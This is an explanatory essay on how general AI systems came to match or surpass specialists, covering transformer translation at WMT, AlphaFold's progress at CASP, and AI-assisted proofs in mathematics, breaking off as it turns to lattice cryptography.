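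Wilks used the sentence "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" against IBM, and it shows what attention adds. In Spanish, "several" is "varias" if the women fell and "varios" if the soldiers did. IBM's language model used only the previous two words, so its only context for "several" was "I saw". Wilks could not imagine how any serious statistical method would get this right.

In a transformer, every word has three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, the network compares its query with the key of every word j:

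weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / (sum of the same expression over all words)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the number of entries in a key. The new list for word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the scaled comparison for "several" is 1 with "soldiers" and 3 with "women", and the other words get almost no weight. The weights are then about 0.12 and 0.88 (e¹ is about 2.7 and e³ about 20.1), so the new list for "several" consists mostly of information about the women. The distance between the words doesn't affect the calculation. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries and keys, so the network can learn from examples that people who are shot at tend to fall.

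The earlier networks had to read a sentence word by word, but a transformer processes all the words at once during training. That suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. On WMT's English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the best previous result. Training took three and a half days on eight processors, while training one network for Google's 2016 service had taken about six days on 96 slower ones.

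The transformer is a general method in Sutton's sense, but its inventors first tested it on translation. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had been publishing on statistical translation at Google since 2008. Machine translation was a hard problem with millions of ready-made examples and an agreed way to score results. Attention also grew out of alignment, an idea from machine translation.

### General language models at WMT

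Developers of large language models trained much larger transformers to predict text of all kinds, and these turned out to translate well. In 2024 the WMT organisers tested, in 11 language pairs, eight language models and four online translation services alongside entries from research teams. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it an overall score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, finished in the top group in nine pairs.

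Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They evaluated 60 systems in 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half of the pairs. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, and the rest were language models and online services. The organisers chose difficult texts. They also supplied whole documents, which probably favours language models, because many older engines translate each sentence separately.

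Konstantin Dranch, one of the organisers, summarised the human evaluation results in a set of slides, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins, followed by an OpenAI model. Dedicated neural engines, such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, scored below the large language models on every task. Google owned both the most successful system and one of the engines it beat, so a forecaster could have predicted the winning company by naming the established leader, even though the leading system had changed from a specialised model to a general-purpose one.

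Systems adapted to translation did best in some language pairs, at least on automatic scores. These are some of the English-to-Chinese results from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers released before the human evaluation. A lower combined rank is better.

| System | Parameters (billions) | Combined rank | CometKiwi score | Score from GPT-4.1 as judge |
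|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 7 | 1.0 | 0.670 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 4.0 | 0.657 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 4.6 | 0.652 | 86.8 |
| Yolu | 14 | 4.8 | 0.687 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 7.1 | 0.618 | 85.1 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT is a small language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained further for translation. It ranked well ahead of models many times its size, although Gemini scored slightly higher with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yolu's scores are a reason to be careful with such rankings. It did best on CometKiwi, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, but its GPT-4.1 score was far below those of the other four. A team can raise its CometKiwi score by using CometKiwi to choose among several candidate translations, and readers may not notice any improvement. The human results, which deserve more weight, favoured the large general models overall.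 Tencent's score is still a reason not to assume that the biggest general model will win in every language.

WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system in the 2026 contest except obvious outliers, in a contrastive format, so that automatic scores would no longer determine which systems got human evaluation. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that the language-model benchmark would concentrate on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the 2026 contest is a weaker guide to what the strongest closed models can do.

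Translation specialists have begun to build on general models, as chess and speech specialists did with neural networks. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by the University of Amsterdam's translation researchers that concentrated on getting better results from language models at the time of use. A language model translates each passage and then refines its attempts one after another. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs (15 comparisons per passage for six candidates), and the candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the final translation. On the 2025 test set, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately, and the group used it in all 23 translation directions.

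## Protein structure prediction: DeepMind's entry into a biologists' contest

Most of the specialists who lost their lead in chess, Go and speech recognition already worked with computers, but in protein structure prediction DeepMind entered a contest that biologists had been running since 1994. It won the hardest category at its first attempt in 2018, and in 2020 it finished so far ahead that the organisers announced a solution to the problem. The company was new to molecular biology, but some of its team were not, and they built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into the winning program.

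### A blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the residues from DNA is easy, but finding one protein's shape in a laboratory takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences. A computer can't try every possible shape, because even a short chain has an astronomical number of them.

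For years it was hard to tell whether prediction methods were improving. Researchers often tested them on structures they already knew, or adjusted them until they worked on a few proteins, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Folding Into Greatness*. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, prevents this by giving contestants only the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published. The contest is held every two years, and in 2018, 98 groups competed on 84 proteins.

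The main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and count the residues that end up near their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 92, the score is 68.

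Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed against DeepMind in 2018, gives a rough guide to these numbers in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20. A score of 50 means the overall arrangement of the chain is about right, 70 means it is accurate, and above 90 the small details are right too. Scores also depend on the type of target. In template-based modelling, the program can adapt the known structure of a similar protein. In free modelling, where DeepMind first stood out, there is no such template.

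### What academics had supplied

Experimenters had been depositing protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, since the 1970s. By 2018 it had 146,000 entries, many of them near-duplicates. Andrew Senior, who led DeepMind's first protein team, pointed out in *Deep Learning for de novo structure modelling* that this was a small dataset for machine learning, since speech researchers had tens of millions of recorded utterances. DeepMind had generated Go positions through self-play, but it could not get more protein structures that way.

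Academic groups had also found a way to infer information about a protein's shape from sequences alone. For example, biologists might line up 1,000 related sequences from different species and find that half have a positively charged residue at position 12 and half have a negatively charged one at position 87. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 sequences would have both. If 450 do, the positions are probably linked, and a likely reason is that they touch in the folded protein, where opposite charges attract. A mutation at one position spoils the fit, so it is more likely to survive if the other position changes too, a pattern researchers call co-evolution.

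Correlation alone is misleading, because if residue 12 touches residue 87, and 87 touches 140, then 12 and 140 will also tend to vary together even though they don't touch. Simple methods from the 1990s did not succeed. From about 2011, several academic groups fitted a single statistical model to all the positions at once, which separates direct links from indirect ones. They used it to predict which residues were in contact, usually defined as within 8 Å of each other. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi credits this work with ending about ten years of almost no progress at CASP.

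Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist who had worked on protein structure since the early 2000s, then brought deep learning to the problem. The co-evolution scores for every pair of residues form a square table, which a convolutional network can process like an image. In 2016, Xu's group used such a network to turn noisy scores into much better contact predictions. AlQuraishi considers their paper on the method the closest thing the field had to AlexNet's victory in image recognition. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a version that predicted distances instead of contacts, and some contestants expected it to win.

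### AlphaFold 1, from alignment to structure

DeepMind's first system, entered at CASP13 in 2018, also predicted distances with a convolutional network. AlQuraishi thinks the two groups had the idea independently. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's four main steps.

1. Alignment. The program searches databases for sequences related to the target, lines them up and calculates co-evolution scores for every pair of residues.
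2. Distances. A network takes these scores and gives each pair of residues a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å.
3. Energy. The program converts the probabilities into an energy, which is low when the distances in a structure agree with the predictions.
4. Minimisation. It starts with a roughly plausible chain and adjusts the angles between residues, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the energy. It repeats this thousands of times from different starting points and keeps the structure with the lowest energy.

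The energy in the third step is mostly a sum over all pairs of residues:

energy = −Σ log [P(distance | sequence) / P(distance | length)]

A second network, given the length of the protein but almost nothing about its sequence, provides a baseline probability that corrects for distances common in any protein. Suppose the main network gives a pair of residues a probability of 0.4 of being about 6 Å apart, and the second network gives 0.05. Placing them 6 Å apart then adds −log(0.4/0.05), or about −2.1, to the score being minimised. If the two probabilities for 12 Å are 0.05 and 0.10, that distance adds about +0.7, so the minimisation pulls the residues together.

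Xu's program used only the most likely distance for each pair. AlphaFold used the probabilities of all the possible distances, so a pair with an uncertain distance had little influence on the result.

Before adopting this design, DeepMind's team relied on fragment assembly, the specialists' usual approach, which builds a structure by trying out many short pieces of chain. The team discovered only midway through CASP that direct minimisation worked, according to its contest slides, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, by Evans, Jumper and colleagues.

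DeepMind's published tests measured how much each part of the energy mattered, using the TM score, which rates the match in overall shape from 0 to 1. The full system averaged about 0.64 on DeepMind's test proteins, compared with 0.27 without the predicted distances. Removing the correction for common distances, the predicted angles or a term that stops atoms from overlapping made only a slight difference. These figures don't support AlQuraishi's earlier statement, written after the contest, that the correction evidently had a large impact.

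At CASP13, AlphaFold reached a TM score of at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 domains (separately folding parts of a protein) that had no clear template. The next best group did so on 14. The final network took about five days to train on eight graphics processors, which many university groups could have afforded, although the team also had to pay for the designs it tried and dropped.

Senior had come from speech recognition at Google and was a co-author of the 2012 paper in which four laboratories pooled their results on deep networks. But DeepMind had advice from David Jones of University College London, who had published on protein structure prediction for many years and helped develop the co-evolution methods. It had also just hired John Jumper, who had spent most of the previous decade modelling proteins.

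### AlQuraishi's verdict on the first jump

AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1 made about 1.8 times the usual progress between contests. The second-best group, Yang Zhang's, improved by almost exactly the expected amount, and AlphaFold added nearly as much again. Since the contests are two years apart, that is 3.6 years of progress in two years, or 1.6 years more than usual. AlQuraishi warned that the usual rate was based on only the three contests between 2012 and 2016, and noted that the field had made about as large a gain between 2014 and 2016, which drew few if any headlines.

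He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and half to sophisticated engineering of the network. About ten DeepMind researchers worked on the project, with "primarily (but certainly not exclusively) ML expertise". They beat dozens of academic groups, whose members probably numbered in the low hundreds.

AlQuraishi also thought the academics already had most of what they needed. Xu had predicted distances but used a fairly simple program to fold the chain. Zhang had one of the best folding programs, I-TASSER, but gave it only predicted contacts. Combining the two approaches might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups were competing and kept their work largely secret until the results came out.

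He called this highly speculative, and by his own estimate it may be too generous. If half the gain came from a better network, combining Xu's network with Zhang's folding program would have missed much of that half. Even so, AlphaFold 1 was not a decisive jump. It gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and Zhang's group was not far behind when template-based modelling is included.

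### AlphaFold 2

Jumper became leader of the protein team, which replaced nearly the whole system before CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 1 had predicted distances, and a separate procedure then found a structure that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that produces the position of every non-hydrogen atom, so training can adjust all its parts to improve the final structure.

The network works with two tables. One holds the aligned sequences themselves, which AlphaFold 1 had reduced to co-evolution scores in advance. The other has an entry for every pair of residues. A series of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, updates each table with information from the other. The blocks use attention, a method that began in machine translation.

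Some of these updates reflect a fact about geometry. If residue A is 4 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 9 Å from C. AlphaFold 2 updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, which makes such rules easy to learn but doesn't enforce them. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi calls this a general principle for problems with a lot of domain knowledge, and says many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose the geometry directly.

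The final part, the structure module, treats each residue as a small rigid triangle that can move independently. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place. Because it can temporarily break the chain, it can correct every part of the protein at once. The whole network then runs three more times on its own output, a process called recycling.

To train the network, DeepMind compared the network's predicted structures with real ones from the viewpoint of each residue in turn and measured how far the atoms were from their proper places. This also taught the network to avoid mirror images, which have the right distances between atoms but the wrong shape. The team also hid some residues in the aligned sequences and had the network fill them in, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words.

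To make up for the shortage of known structures, the team also trained on predicted ones. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions that the network rated as reliable. The team then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and known structures, which considerably improved accuracy.

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90. Jumper and colleagues reported that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Andrei Lupas, one of the judges, told Chemistry World (2020) that his department had been trying to solve one of the target structures for ten years, and that AlphaFold's prediction allowed it to do so in half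 an hour.

DeepMind's result was a decisive jump on the task that CASP had set. AlQuraishi, who had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade, wrote that the core field had been "blown to pieces". But some of the praise went too far. The crystallographer John Helliwell objected in *DeepMind and CASP14* that the contest covered single proteins and domains rather than complexes of several proteins, and that predicting where metals and other small molecules attach was still unsolved.

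At first he guessed that academics would have needed ten years to do the same, while a friend guessed two. After reading the full paper, which he also reviewed for the journal, he settled on at least five or six years. His estimate is a judgement about DeepMind's lead over its rivals rather than a measurement against a trend, but it is far smaller than the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found.

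DeepMind trained the network on 128 TPU cores (64 chips) for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four days. One training run therefore took roughly two chip-years, about as much chip time as AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish, though on a newer type of chip. The whole project used far more, since the team trained five final models as well as the earlier ones. AlQuraishi considered the amount of training large by academic standards but unsurprising for this kind of problem, and he thought many of the paper's ideas did not come from computing power or engineering.

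### Jumper and the knowledge in the network

Jumper started out in physics. According to the BBVA Foundation's *John Michael Jumper*, he left a doctorate at Cambridge with a master's degree and spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research, a company that simulates how proteins move. In 2011 he began a doctorate in theoretical chemistry at the University of Chicago. He "knew no chemistry" when he arrived, he told UChicago News in *How an 'accidental chemist' honed his approach at UChicago*. For his thesis he wrote a program that used machine learning to simulate folding. He joined DeepMind in October 2017.

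By then he had been modelling proteins for about nine years, so he counts as a domain insider if the domain is protein modelling. If it is structure prediction, he came from a neighbouring field, because simulating how a protein chain folds is a different problem from predicting its final shape. Either way, the leader of AlphaFold 2 was not a machine-learning generalist new to proteins. The paper's one author from outside DeepMind, Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, specialised in searching and grouping protein sequences.

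In 2024 Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), Jumper describes how, after AlphaFold 1, the team spent some time predicting structures without evolutionary information to learn how to build physics into a network. This also forced the team to give up its highly tuned older systems. When the team returned to evolutionary data, it designed network operations to match the scientific problem, and the results improved almost immediately.

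DeepMind tested how much each part contributed by removing it, a procedure called ablation. The most obviously physical part, a final adjustment using a standard model of the forces between atoms, removed some impossible bond angles and overlaps but left accuracy unchanged. A network with either of the two forms of triangle update was still highly accurate, though using both was better. AlQuraishi noticed that removing the structure module's special form of attention, which works with positions in space, made almost no difference as long as recycling remained.

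The built-in knowledge may have mattered more than these results suggest. Asked which parts mattered, Jumper answered "All of it", and DeepMind's tests on its sequence data show how a part can matter even when removing it alone does little harm. The program drew on two large databases of proteins from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Removing one lowered the GDT_TS score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each database could largely make up for the loss of the other, so both looked unimportant when tested one at a time. Recycling and the special attention probably overlap in a similar way, because both refine a rough structure.

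The ablations therefore show that AlphaFold 2 did not depend on any single piece of protein knowledge, but they don't show how well it would have done with none. Jumper and colleagues argue that the physical and geometric design helped the network learn far more efficiently from known structures. This seems plausible, given how few there were. The team did not write rules about proteins, and the network learned to form hydrogen bonds, for example, without a formula for scoring them. So AlphaFold 2 supports Sutton's preference for learning over handwritten rules, but it is a poor example of a general method that succeeded without domain knowledge.

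### Why DeepMind and not a university or drug company

AlQuraishi credited AlphaFold 2's success first to the people who built it. He complained that others talked about the team as an "amorphous blob", when a different group at DeepMind would probably have had a different result. He ranked the way DeepMind organised its research second, though money also helped.

University laboratories depend on students and junior researchers, who leave after a few years and need publications of their own. DeepMind had experienced professionals who stayed on one project, had few administrative duties and could share the credit. Eighteen people were joint first authors of its CASP14 abstract. It also employed software engineers to make large training runs work, a job that hardly exists in academic laboratories. Its researchers could exchange results continually, while academic groups often waited for the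 next CASP to do so.

He was harsher about drug companies. Protein structure matters far more to their business than to Google's, and some had private collections of structures that rivalled the Protein Data Bank for certain protein families. But their researchers concentrated on individual drugs and did little work on general methods. He described DeepMind as "a complete outsider to the field", which was true of the company but not of Jumper or Jones.

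This explanation comes from a well-informed competitor, and nobody has tested it. The effect of organisation is also hard to separate from that of money, because a university with DeepMind's budget could have hired engineers and kept its researchers longer. But money alone can't explain why the drug companies, which had plenty of it, never seriously tried. The choice of problem must also have helped. DeepMind's slides list clear goals and rich data as reasons for working on proteins, and biologists had spent decades providing both.

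### The specialists catch up

Baker's laboratory, which came second at CASP14, began with the few details that DeepMind gave at the conference. The group met weekly to try out the ideas and within months had built RoseTTAFold, a network that passes information between the sequence, a table of distances and a three-dimensional structure. Its accuracy approached that of AlphaFold 2, according to *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. AlQuraishi warned against using this to judge how soon academics would have solved the problem alone, since they now knew that it could be solved and roughly how. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, which let other groups build on it directly.

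In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It has less built-in knowledge of proteins than AlphaFold 2. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which starts with randomly scattered atoms and gradually moves them into place. This model does without AlphaFold 2's rigid triangles and special attention mechanism, though AlphaFold 3 keeps the triangle updates for pairs of residues. The change fits Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about protein-folding systems.

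DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited its use, then released the code that November for non-commercial purposes. By then other developers were producing their own versions. The start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1 in September, and researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. AlQuraishi's laboratory helped develop another open version, OpenFold3.

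DeepMind did not enter CASP16 in 2024, and academic groups led the contest, mostly by running AlphaFold models more skilfully than the default settings allow. They improved the alignments, generated many candidate structures and looked for better ways to choose among them. Jianlin Cheng's group at the University of Missouri and Daisuke Kihara's at Purdue, both long-standing CASP competitors, produced the best candidates for protein complexes. Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda's team was well ahead of everyone else on antibodies and the molecules they bind, which were among the hardest targets, with a success rate above 60 per cent. Kozakov and Vajda had spent many years on docking, the problem of how separate molecules fit together, and did not use AlphaFold as their main tool.

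## Mathematics and cryptography: general models guided by specialists

AlphaFold works only on molecules. DeepMind's first big success in competition mathematics, in 2024, also came from specialised systems, but a year later the company did better with Gemini, its general-purpose language model. By the autumn of 2026, general models from OpenAI and Anthropic were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Both companies employed mathematicians, but how much they contributed varied greatly from one proof to the next.

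### From AlphaProof to Gemini

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies handwritten rules of geometry until it finds no new facts. Suppose the system has to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine gets stuck, the language model might add M, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that they are congruent and the two angles are equal. To train the first version's language model, DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each fact back to the points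 its proof needed. This produced about 100 million proofs without any human examples.

AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Say a program has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean's library defines an even number as one of the form r + r, so the program can assume a = k + k and b = m + m, and must find an r with a + b = r + r. If it tries r = k + m, simple algebra finishes the proof, but if it tries r = k, the algebra fails and Lean reports an error. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the finished proof and rejects faulty arguments, even fluent ones.

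Lean checks whether a proof is correct, which gave DeepMind something like the definite result at the end of a Go game. The company reused AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search. The position is whatever the program still has to prove, a move is a line of Lean, and a win is a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from English into Lean for the program to practice on. Mistranslations did little harm, because the program could still learn from trying to prove or disprove a wrongly translated problem.

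AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while students get four and a half hours for three problems. People also had to translate the contest problems into Lean. The team was mixed, like AlphaGo's. It included Thomas Hubert, David Silver and Aja Huang, who had worked on DeepMind's game programs, and Eric Wieser, a maintainer of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib.

In 2025 a version of Gemini called Deep Think read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Both models were first trained on general text, then trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Deep Think also explores several chains at once.

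DeepMind still used specialist knowledge, training the model on selected good solutions and adding general advice about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Thang Luong led both AlphaGeometry 2 and the Gemini effort, so the shift was partly researchers changing their own method. Specialised systems hadn't fallen behind yet, since the start-up Harmonic also reached gold-medal level that summer with a program that worked in Lean.

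### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by treating each number x as if it had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which here is 1,000. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

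In August 2026 Anthropic's language model, Claude, made progress on a related question with almost no mathematical guidance. Anthropic had asked it to work on the hypothesis itself. It failed, but in the process proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before. According to TechSpot, the human input was largely encouragement, such as telling the model to keep going. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the work afterwards.

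Alpöge did much more in November. He is a number theorist. He is also a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows and now works at Anthropic (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In his announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to tackle this problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. He and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy setting", and he guided the work to the corresponding real setting. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

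Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the one example Alpöge gives of this. The proof derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the hypothesis. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions.

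Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude therefore looked at chains of theta lifts, in which each link stands in for one repetition. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

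The proof also uses much earlier human mathematics. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, standard tools of modern number theory, alongside the theta lifts. A competitor's work may have helped too. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. It ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November.

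Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that the accompanying outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several separately written checkers accepted the whole proof.

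The last check matters because, as Aaronson points out, Lean's kernel has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is sound. Aaronson also observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting so far, while several without one had.

People disagree about how much Alpöge mattered. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He adds that it relied on Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalized in Lean over several years. Quanta Magazine likewise judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician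 who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power.

To separate the two, somebody would have to give the same model and budget to a person without Alpöge's training. The nearest thing to such a test came three days after his announcement. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and that OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem compares two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers a, b, c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As the square grows, the work needed to compute the determinant stays manageable, while the work for the permanent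 grows faster than any fixed power of the square's size.

Anthropic's lower bound on that work is slightly stronger, but two rival companies had solved the same problem, which suggests that the newest models mattered more than any one mathematician there. This is weaker evidence about the Riemann hypothesis, and the shared date may only mean that OpenAI published when it saw Anthropic's proof.

The size of the jump is hard to measure because mathematicians solve an open problem only once, so there is no trend line to compare it with. Forecasts offer a rough substitute. Shortly before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the expected date for a proof at about 2035, which makes the jump nine years. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters had not updated their numbers, so the real surprise was probably smaller. But Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just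 solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

### OpenAI's October proofs

OpenAI's models seem to have worked with much less guidance. OpenAI says in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October and said most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But for a September result on the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88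 hours*.

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. A constraint might be "y is one more than x", with the last value followed by the first. If all the constraints can hold, the game is easy, because a player can guess one value and work out the rest. If only 99 per cent can hold, a single bad constraint makes the values worked out after it wrong. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a game in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

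Proofs in this area often encode each value as a long table of bits and then test the table with random noise. The standard "long code" for the second of three values lists the second digit of every binary string from 000 to 111, which gives 00110011. A test picks one of the strings at random, flips each digit with a 5 per cent chance, and checks whether the table has the same entry for both versions. This table passes 95 per cent of the time, because only a flip of the second digit changes the entry. A table that records whether the sum of all three digits is odd passes only about 86 per cent of the time. The test therefore favours tables that encode a single value.

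Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her text to him saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither the long code nor a known shorter one. She also complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. These were first impressions, but few people were better placed to recognise a new construction.

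They also suggest a change since May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said then that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. An outsider who doesn't share such a belief has an advantage, though the model used mathematical tools that specialists had made.

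Specialists outside OpenAI had no comparable model for the Unique Games problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, first heard of the proof through messages from friends on 11 September. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result before OpenAI released its proof.

On 26 October OpenAI followed with a computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have some mass, was still open in late November.

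Earlier that year, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had formalized a simpler four-dimensional theory in Lean, in which particles do not interact. Yang–Mills theory is much harder because its force carriers interact with one another. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November, but reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Credit for AlphaFold's ideas had also been questioned, but here the missing credit makes it harder to tell how far the model went beyond what specialists already knew.

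### HAWK and the lattice results

Cryptography offers a more practical test, because a successful attack can make a system unsafe even if nobody finds the underlying mathematics interesting. The 2026 attacks concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A few vectors describe a lattice if their whole-number combinations reach every point. For example, (5, 3) and (8, 5) describe the ordinary grid of whole-number points, because

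5 × (5, 3) − 3 × (8, 5) = (1, 0)

5 × (8, 5) − 8 × (5, 3) = (0, 1)

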